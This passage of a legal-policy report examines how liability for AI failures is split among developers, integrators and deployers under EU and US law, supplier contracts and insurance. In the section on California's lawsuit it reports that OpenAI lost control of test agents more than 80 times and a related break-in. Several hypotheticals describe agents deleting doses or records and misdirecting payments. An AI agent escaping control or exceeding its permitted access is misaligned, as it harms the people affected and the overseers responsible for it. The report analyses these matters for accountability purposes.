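According to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, the difficulty of finding one culprit has already led some to argue for strict liability or enterprise liability. In its broadest form, enterprise liability treats the firms behind a product as one business.

Colorado's new AI law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases. Where fault is divided, a small change in the percentages can greatly change what a defendant owes. Under some American rules, a defendant with at least 51 per cent of the fault can owe the whole award, while one with 50 per cent owes only half. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gives mock jurors such cases to test whether they adjust the percentages to get the result they want. If real jurors do, a precise division of fault may partly reflect who they think should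 pay.

### The limited view each firm has

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm cannot tell who is involved. A firm generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but little beyond that. In the discharge-summary example, the hospital might not know which developer trained the model.

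Even firms that know each other may not know what the others have done. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in a chain can see only the standing instructions it added. A hospital therefore couldn't tell whether its vendor had dropped a confirmation policy like the one in OpenAI's office tests.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no firm knows enough about both a model's development and its use to assess the risks reliably. This is a problem whether responsibility is sole or shared. A developer or deployer with sole responsibility would lack information the other has, and sharing responsibility works only if the firms also share what they know. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking how data moves along the supply chain and having AI suppliers check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks do. But customer checks reveal only one or two steps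 of the chain. Reed and colleagues add that a deployer may not know what information to ask for, and its supplier may not understand what the deployer needs.

People who see only part of a system can also feel less responsible for it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility. A summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website attributes this to modular software, which lets engineers use a component without knowing how it works. The interviews are too few to show how common the attitude is, and they predate today's AI agents. But an engineer who builds a medical records tool on someone else's model could easily assume that the model's developer has checked its medical knowledge, while the developer assumes that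 the tool's maker will.

### Duties that nobody performs

Firms that formally share a duty can all neglect it if each assumes that another will carry it out. Suppose a developer, a vendor and a hospital are all supposed to test whether a model confuses prescriptions. Each firm thinks each of the others is 80 per cent likely to run the test, so it sees only a 4 per cent chance that neither will. If all three decide to save money by relying on the others, the model goes untested.

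Overlapping duties are valuable when every firm carries them out. If three firms each ran their own test and independently missed a fault 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.8 per cent. One way to get this benefit is to make a named firm responsible for each test and require it to share the results, so that the others know what remains to be done.

The Berkeley profile does not go this far. Several firms can meet its condition for the same task. For example, a hospital and its vendor might both be able to test the records tool, and each could reasonably read the profile as assigning the testing to the other.

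## What the law now requires of developers and deployers

Most European and US rules on catastrophic AI risk apply to developers. A deployer's legal duties depend mainly on what it uses a model for, such as scoring loan applicants or running a power grid, and on whether a regulator already supervises its industry.

### Duties of model developers in the EU

Under the AI Act, a model's developer is its provider, and an integrator is the provider of the product it builds on that model. A hospital that used API access to build its own assistant would be both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

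*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform firms that want to build on the model, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The information for those firms must explain what the model can and cannot do. According to the European Commission, it includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and the origin of its training data, and providers must supply it without waiting for a request.

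The developer owes this information to integrators, not to deployers. A hospital that buys a finished product learns about the underlying model only if the vendor passes the information on. The Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, but most office software is not classed as high-risk.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. The risk assessment must cover the use of the model as well as its development (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). A developer therefore has to consider what its customers might do with the model, even though it cannot see much of what they do.

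The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. By late November it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a bank that still uses one of those models may be using one that its developer does not yet have to document.

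### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can become a provider under either of two separate tests, one for the model and one for the system built on it.

Under the European Commission's interpretation, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a bank would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning that took 10²¹ operations would use a ten-thousandth of that amount. Even a bank that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

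The high threshold spares thousands of firms from paperwork, but it may also mean that nobody has to update a model's documentation when modest fine-tuning gives it new biases and risks. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers from the Commission's guidelines that responsibility stays with the original developer, even though it did not make the change and may not know about it. This may not apply if the customer sells the modified model under its own name.

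The test for systems does not depend on computing power. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer, distributor or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

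A bank could meet the third condition without training a model. If it bought a general office AI assistant and told staff to score loan applicants with it, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have all of a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system complies with the Act.

The original provider must help the new one. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, specifies that this help consists of documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. A developer that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and access it will give. Breaching either duty can now lead to fines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus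 on AI* (2026).

These rules address the problem that each firm in the chain knows too little about the others, but they apply only to high-risk systems. The original provider can also avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a statement would take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the information it needed to perform them.

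The phrase "substantially modifies" is also hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question and on responsibilities along the value chain.

### Duties of deployers of high-risk systems

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. AI systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts are also high-risk. A tool that drafts marketing emails is not high-risk, however capable the model it runs on.

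Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

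Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. A hospital whose vendor stores the logs may therefore have none of its own to examine after an accident. The Act treats banks as having met their monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the starting date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed, so companies should not plan on another extension if the standards are late again.

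Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without any of these duties, while a public hospital with the same system would have less than three years to comply. The amended article does not specify what happens if the vendor replaces the underlying model, which could change the system's behaviour more than a redesign of everything else.

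The grid operator from the earlier example would probably have these duties from December 2027. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for convenience or better performance from the definition of a safety component, but it still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which seems to cover an agent that can black out a region.

Some lighter duties already apply to deployers. They must help their staff learn about AI, avoid a list of prohibited uses, and disclose deepfakes. These rules apply even if a firm has no technical control over the model. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that the Commission's transparency guidelines, published in November, define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use the system and for how it is used.

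Supervision is also divided between model and system. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and most systems built by the same company as the model. If another company builds the system, national authorities supervise it and usually the deployer too. An investigation into the hospital's assistant could therefore require the AI Office to examine the model and a national authority to examine the product and the ward.

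### The revised Product Liability Directive

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so people who are harmed have to rely on liability law for compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

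Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person still has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive treats software, including AI systems that customers use over a network, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, if the manufacturer controls the updates.

A firm is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has one made and sells it under its own name, or develops one for its own use. The vendor of a prescribing agent would be its manufacturer. The model's developer would count as the manufacturer of a component, and would also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

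A deployer that only uses what it bought is not a manufacturer. If the agent deleted 40 patients' evening doses, the patients who became ill could claim full compensation from the vendor or the developer under the directive, regardless of the contracts between those firms. Their claim against the hospital would come under national medical negligence law. A hospital that had developed the agent itself could face both kinds of claim.

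The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect is likely. Courts have not yet had to decide what makes a general-purpose model defective. This may be the hardest question in such a case, because every model makes some mistakes.

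Even after a catastrophe, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. If PocketOS had been a European company, it could not have used the directive to claim for its deleted customer database. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, however large. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

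### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce it. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

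New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors first wrote stricter rules, but the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers.

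These laws impose no duties on deployers, so they do not require a hospital or bank to assess a frontier model, report the model's failures or tell anybody that it uses one. California and New York also do not let victims sue under these statutes, so an injured person must rely on older law, such as negligence.

California's statute leaves one uncertainty for large deployers, because it counts fine-tuning together with the model's original training towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Read literally, it might make a bank a frontier developer for slightly fine-tuning a model already above the threshold, and many banks have more than $500 million in revenue. The legislature probably did not intend this, since the bank would have to produce a framework for catastrophic risks that it had done almost nothing to create. The EU's one-third rule avoids the problem.

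Colorado, by contrast, regulates deployers directly. In 2024 its legislature passed a law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home, and it has since postponed and then rewritten that law. The law covers fair treatment of individuals, so a deployer could comply fully and still give an agent dangerous access to a power grid.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. It would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, which resembles the European approach. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies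 still have to comply with these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He brought two claims under laws much older than SB 53. One alleges unfair competition, which in California includes unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or many people.

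Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, despite knowing they were dangerous, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One alleged incident involved non-public data on Australian government websites.

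OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand its models' behaviour, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He told the Associated Press that it would continue to work with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

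The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how the company works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could affect OpenAI far more than the penalties.

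The case matters to deployers because neither claim is limited to companies that train models. If the court accepts that unsafe testing of AI agents can be a public nuisance, an attorney general could try the same argument against a company that recklessly used agents in its own business. The argument would be harder to make against an ordinary deployer, which would rarely know as much about the danger as Bonta alleges OpenAI did.

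### How financial regulators supervise banks and their suppliers

Financial law gives deployers much stricter duties than general AI law does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. It covers the technology services they buy, whether or not those services use AI.

Under DORA, a bank stays fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations when it hands work to a supplier. It must keep a register of its technology contracts, assess whether it depends too heavily on one company, and plan how to leave suppliers that support important functions. Contracts for those functions must give the bank and its supervisors rights of access and inspection. The bank also has to report a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, even if the fault lies entirely with a supplier.

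DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. They can request information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A supplier can refuse to follow a recommendation if it explains why, but national authorities can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using that supplier. The supervisors' first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google develops frontier models, but it was listed because so many financial firms use its cloud.

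The UK has a similar system for "critical third parties". The Treasury designates the suppliers, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

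British regulators have shown that they will hold a bank responsible for a supplier's failure. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which a sister company had built and operated. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and the bank paid £32.7 million in compensation. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that the bank supervised the supplier properly. A bank whose AI agent failed in the same way could expect similar treatment, because the rules make no exception for software that is hard to understand.

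Both systems are mainly about whether a service is secure and keeps running. Supervisors could find that a model is available 99.99 per cent of the time and well protected against intruders without learning how often it makes errors, such as misreading an invoice.

### A bank's agent that sends money to the wrong accounts

Suppose a German bank buys a payments agent from an integrator, which built it on an American developer's model. The developer updates the model, and over one weekend the agent sends €250 million of business customers' payments to the wrong accounts. The money is gone before anyone notices. The customers' suppliers lose a further €150 million because, without these payments, they cannot pay their staff or complete their own orders. The suppliers have no contract with the bank, the integrator or the developer.

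The customers are in the best position because EU payment law requires a bank that sends a payment to the wrong account to restore the money, although business customers can agree to different terms. The bank therefore probably owes its customers €250 million. It must also report the incident under DORA, and its supervisors can demand changes or impose penalties.

The AI Act adds little. The agent isn't high-risk, because it handles payments, and the only financial uses listed as high-risk are credit scoring and certain kinds of insurance. So the bank would have none of the duties in Article 26, even after December 2027. This could change if the agent worked with other agents to decide who gets a loan. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines cover linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The developer had to assess systemic risks before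 the update, but it owed that duty to the public authorities, not to the suppliers.

The suppliers can still demand that the bank's customers pay their invoices, with interest for the delay. At 10 per cent a year, interest on €250 million for 30 days would be about €2 million. The Product Liability Directive does not cover the remaining losses of roughly €148 million, because the suppliers are companies and the losses are purely financial. The suppliers could sue for negligence under national law, but German law usually does not make a company compensate strangers for financial harm it causes carelessly. French law has no general rule against such claims, so a supplier in Lyon that could prove fault and a direct link to its loss might recover money that a supplier in Munich could not.

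If the bank, its customers and the suppliers were American, the result would be much the same. Under the commercial code that the states have adopted, a bank that pays the wrong person generally bears the loss, but it owes for knock-on losses only if it agreed in writing to cover them. Courts in most states also reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial harm. SB 53 would not apply, since an honest payment error is not among its listed causes and €400 million is well below its threshold of $1 billion. An attorney general could sue for unfair business practices, but the court could make the companies return only what they had gained, and nobody gained the €148 million that the suppliers lost.

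In the UK, the bank would again have to restore its customers' money, and regulators could fine both the bank and the responsible manager. A 2006 House of Lords ruling would count against the suppliers. In that case, Barclays had carelessly allowed payments out of accounts that a court had frozen at the request of the customs authorities. The Lords ruled that Barclays owed the authorities no duty of care, even though it had received the order and the loss was easy to foresee. The suppliers would be in a weaker position than the authorities were, because the bank might never have heard of them.

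The table shows what each firm owes under the laws described here, leaving aside any promises in contracts.

| | To regulators | To the bank's customers | To the unpaid suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Documentation, risk assessment and incident reports | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Integrator | Little, as the agent is not high-risk | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Bank | Resilience, supervision of suppliers and incident reports | The misdirected €250 million | Usually nothing |

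There are good reasons to deny the suppliers' claims. A single payment error can affect a long chain of businesses, and a bank that had to compensate all of them might charge far more for every payment or stop offering the service. But the rule also lets the bank, the integrator and the developer ignore €148 million of harm when they decide how much to spend on safety.

The result would be different if the harm were physical. If a faulty agent caused a fatal blackout, the victims' families could claim under the Product Liability Directive against the integrator and the developer, provided they could show that a defect caused the deaths. The grid operator would be subject to national law and the rules for its industry. Businesses that lost only a week's sales would be in the same position as the unpaid suppliers.

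After repaying its customers, the bank will want to recover the €250 million from the integrator, which will blame the developer. The bank cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because it is a company with a financial loss. The AI Act does not provide for compensation between firms. DORA requires the bank to have a written contract with the integrator but does not set how much the integrator must pay if its product fails.

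## How contracts and insurance divide the losses

Whether the German bank can recover its €250 million depends mostly on its contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the developer. Developers' standard terms leave nearly all of a large loss with the customer. Insurance can cover part of it, but insurers are wary of a risk that could bring claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day.

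### What developers promise about the service

A warranty is a promise about a product, and a customer can claim damages if the promise is false. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the models "as is" and "as available". Anthropic expressly declines to promise that answers will be accurate or complete, or that the service will run without interruption. If Claude invented a diagnosis in a discharge summary, the hospital would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its contract.

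In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI went slightly further and warranted that its services would work, in all material respects, as its documentation described. That protects a customer if a documented feature stops working, but OpenAI did not guarantee accurate answers. A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* already included the warranty and the cap on damages described below.

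Neither Anthropic's main terms nor OpenAI's 2025 agreement sets a minimum uptime, so a customer that wants one needs a separate agreement. Suppliers that promise uptime usually pay for failures with credits against later bills. A customer that spends $1 million a year would get about $8,300 from a 10 per cent credit for one bad month.

Customers also get little protection when a model changes. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to tell customers if an update materially reduced what the service could do. A customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice if it did. But an update that made an agent misread more prescriptions might not count as reducing what the service could do, and a hospital could easily need more than five business days to notice the errors. Anthropic's main terms set no notice period for changing a model, although Anthropic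 must give 30 days' notice before ending a contract without cause.

Anthropic can suspend access if the law prohibits it from supplying a customer, if supplying the customer becomes materially more expensive, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off. It accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Under these terms, a firm that lost Fable 5 to a government order could not claim 18 days of overtime costs from Anthropic. Google Cloud can suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable use policy and does not fix the problem within 24 hours, according to a machine-generated summary from ConductAtlas.

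### What customers agree to do

Anthropic makes customers responsible for judging whether an answer suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Customers must also warn their own users to check factual claims independently. A hospital that put Claude into an app for patients would have to give patients this warning, and it would be responsible for everything that happened under its account.

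OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, place similar duties on customers who use its agentic features. Customers decide what access and authority to give these features and are responsible for the actions those features take, including any payments. If an agent paid the wrong supplier, OpenAI would treat the payment as the customer's responsibility. Customers must provide oversight that suits the possible consequences. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

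These duties make sense where the customer controls the danger, but the contracts also make customers responsible for faults that only the developer could have found.

### Who defends whom against outsiders' claims

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other party to a contract. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others offered indemnities for intellectual property claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. If a publisher sued a bank because a model had reproduced the publisher's articles, the developer would defend the bank and pay any damages.

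These protections have important exceptions. Anthropic doesn't cover claims that arise because the customer modified an answer or combined it with technology from elsewhere, which is much of what integrators do. OpenAI withdraws its protection for an answer if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, and it doesn't cover beta services. Google's indemnity for answers covers only unmodified ones, according to the wording in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google Cloud's (2026) April list of covered services, since replaced, specified "generally available" versions of Gemini, so a firm testing a preview version should not have assumed that it was covered.

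These indemnities do not cover claims from a patient who misses a dose or a supplier who goes unpaid. The customer may even have to protect the developer against such claims. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to any application the customer had built. If patients sued OpenAI over a vendor's prescribing tool, the vendor might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic's customers must indemnify it against claims related to their inputs or to certain breaches of Anthropic's rules. A developer could argue that almost any harmful answer is related to an input. Anthropic's customers do not have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's violation of the law or breach of the contract.

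### A $200 million loss under the standard cap

Suppose a company pays a developer $1 million a year for a model that runs its warehouses. A faulty update makes the model send the wrong commands, and the total loss is $200 million: $20 million of damaged equipment, $60 million of lost profits and $120 million of harm to other people.

Under Anthropic's terms, neither side owes the other for lost profits or other indirect losses. Other damages are capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the harm. The company could recover at most $1 million, or 0.5 per cent of the loss. If it had been a customer for only three months, the limit would be about $250,000.

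The company might well get nothing, because the cap is only an upper limit. It would have to prove that Anthropic had breached the contract or was otherwise liable, and Anthropic promised very little. It would also have to make its case to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, and could not join other customers in a class action. Arbitration is usually private, so other companies affected by the same fault might never hear about the case.

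OpenAI's 2025 agreement also capped damages at a year's payments, except for gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. If the company could prove that OpenAI was grossly negligent, it could in principle recover the full $200 million. Google Cloud's general terms have used a similar cap.

Anthropic and OpenAI both exempt indemnities from the caps, which helps a customer that faces a copyright claim. But if the people who suffered the $120 million in harm sued the developer, and the claim fell within the customer's indemnity, the customer could owe the developer the full amount. The developer would owe the customer no more than $1 million for the same accident.

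A cap on liability makes commercial sense. If such an accident had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a developer with unlimited liability would expect to pay $2 million a year for a customer that brought in only $1 million. It would have to charge perhaps three times as much or refuse the customer. Many customers use a model only to draft emails and would not want to pay for protection against warehouse accidents.

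The cap also weakens the developer's reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a test that costs $100,000 a year would halve the risk. With unlimited liability, the test would reduce the developer's expected damages by $1 million a year. With the cap, it would reduce them by only $5,000 a year, from $10,000 to $5,000. If damages were the developer's only concern, it would skip the test. In practice, a developer also has to consider its reputation, regulators, and outsiders who can sue it directly.

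### Why integrators say they cannot promise more

A deployer that buys from an integrator may never see the developer's terms, but those terms still affect what the integrator is willing to promise. According to a guide on Mondaq for companies that buy AI agents, integrators typically say in negotiations that they buy models on standard terms they cannot change. They say they had no part in building the model, can't see its training data and can't test every answer, and that they often get no earlier notice than anyone else when a developer plans to alter or retire a model. They also argue that if they promised their customers the model would behave well and it did not, they would have no matching claim against the developer.

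The last point is a serious problem for a small firm. Suppose a vendor sells a records assistant to 50 hospitals for $1 million a year each and pays the developer $10 million a year for the model. Every contract caps liability at one year's fees. An update then costs each hospital $20 million, or $1 billion in total. If the vendor and the developer are both liable, the vendor owes the hospitals $50 million but can recover only $10 million from the developer. The vendor loses $40 million and the hospitals lose $950 million. If the vendor had promised to cover the hospitals' losses in full, it would owe $1 billion and could still recover only $10 million.

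### The reply from the cloud disputes

Buyers can answer that some suppliers made this argument before, when they moved their software to the cloud. Traditional outsourcing contracts held a supplier responsible for its subcontractors' failures, but these suppliers argued that an outage at a big cloud company was more like a power cut. They tried to exclude cloud outages from their uptime promises, or to limit the customer's compensation to whatever they recovered from the cloud company.

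According to Mondaq, customers refused because the supplier had chosen the cloud company, signed a contract with it and built its product around it, while the customer had no contract with the cloud company. Suppliers eventually accepted more responsibility and managed the added risk with backup systems, recovery plans, insurance and higher prices. In the meantime, many early customers moved to the cloud only work for which the available protections were adequate.

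The comparison supports the buyers on one important point, since an integrator also chooses its model and charges for the finished product. But an integrator cannot guard against a bad model as easily as a supplier could guard against an outage. A cloud failure mostly affected whether software was available and secure, and a second data centre could solve much of the problem. A model also determines what the product does. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that reads a complaint, checks the customer's account and issues a credit. If the developer adjusts the model, the agent stays online but may start crediting the wrong people, and running the same model in a second data centre would not prevent this.

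### Narrower promises that an integrator can keep

As a compromise, Mondaq recommends that integrators promise what they control. An integrator can't guarantee that every decision an agent makes will be right, but it can agree to limits on which systems the agent may enter, how much money it may move and when a person must approve an action. If the agent breaks those limits, the integrator compensates the customer, unless the customer's own instructions caused the problem.

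Within the limits, the two firms can agree on a measurable standard. For example, a bank might require an integrator's agent to send at least 999 of every 1,000 test payments to the right account and to refer unclear cases to staff. The integrator would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model, tell the bank what had changed and keep records of what the agent did. The bank could suspend the agent until it passed the test. If the agent kept failing, the bank could end the contract with a refund and help moving the work elsewhere.

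These promises are much more useful than a general assurance that the agent is safe, because the bank can check whether the integrator has kept them. They can also prevent some losses. In the $200 million example, a test before the warehouses accepted the update might have found the fault, whereas tripling the cap would have returned at most another $2 million.

A narrow promise still leaves some losses with the customer. An agent that meets the standard could misdirect one payment in 1,000, and that payment might be for €50 million. A customer that knows it bears this loss under the contract can lower the payment limit or buy insurance. A large bank may also be able to negotiate rights directly with the developer, but Mondaq accepts that this will not always be possible, and a small hospital has little chance of getting such rights.

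### Why insurers fear linked losses

Insurers can cover large losses if those losses happen to different customers at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million in a year. The insurer expects ten claims totalling $100 million. If the losses are independent, their standard deviation is $10 million times the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about $31 million.

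Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that hits them all at once. Each firm still has a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million, and the insurer's expected claims are still $100 million. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion.

| | Independent losses | One event hits every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
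| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of claims above $200 million | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Claims in a one-in-a-hundred bad year | About $180 million | $10 billion |

If losses were independent, an insurer with $200 million available for claims would run short in fewer than one year in 500. If losses were linked, it would need $10 billion to be sure of paying every claim. If investors wanted an extra 8 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to pay them $800 million a year, or $800,000 for each insured firm. Each firm would then pay roughly $900,000 a year for cover that paid out an average of $100,000 a year, and most would probably refuse.

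Real losses fall between these extremes, but as the earlier correlation formula shows, even a moderate correlation leaves a risk that insurers cannot remove by adding customers. Insurers manage the same problem with hurricanes partly by covering houses on different coasts, but a faulty model can affect firms in every country on the same day. Past claims also give insurers little basis for estimating the risk of such a rare event.

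### AI exclusions in ordinary policies

Many older policies do not explicitly include or exclude AI, so a hospital's liability insurance might pay for an injury that an AI agent caused. Insurers have begun to clarify their wording. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, and a narrower one affects only claims such as defamation and copyright infringement in advertising.

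In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm with that exclusion could lose cover for a claim because software it had bought for another purpose contained an AI assistant. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

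The exclusions are optional, so two hospitals with otherwise similar policies may have very different protection. Cyber insurance won't necessarily cover the excluded losses. Cyber policies often cover intrusions, but an agent deleting records with valid credentials is not an intrusion. Many also exclude losses from government orders, which could rule out a claim for an event like the suspension of Fable 5.

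### Insurance written for AI

Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a policy that covers legal claims and losses when an AI tool underperforms. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the policy, and Armilla tests the tool before insuring it. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95 per cent of the time in the test but later only 85 per cent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

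This kind of policy suits a deployer that mainly worries an update will make its model worse. It is less useful for losses from the 5 per cent of answers that were already wrong, or from a rare fault the test missed. The insurer's assessment may be as valuable to a small firm as the payout, because the insurer has a financial reason to look for problems and the expertise to find them.

Insurers limit what they pay under each policy, partly to control the total they could owe after one event. A $25 million policy would cover an eighth of the $200 million warehouse loss. An insurer could also ask which models its customers use and stop covering new users of a model when too many of its customers already rely on it. This would protect the insurer but leave users of the most popular models with the fewest insurers to choose from.

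### Losses that no contract can move

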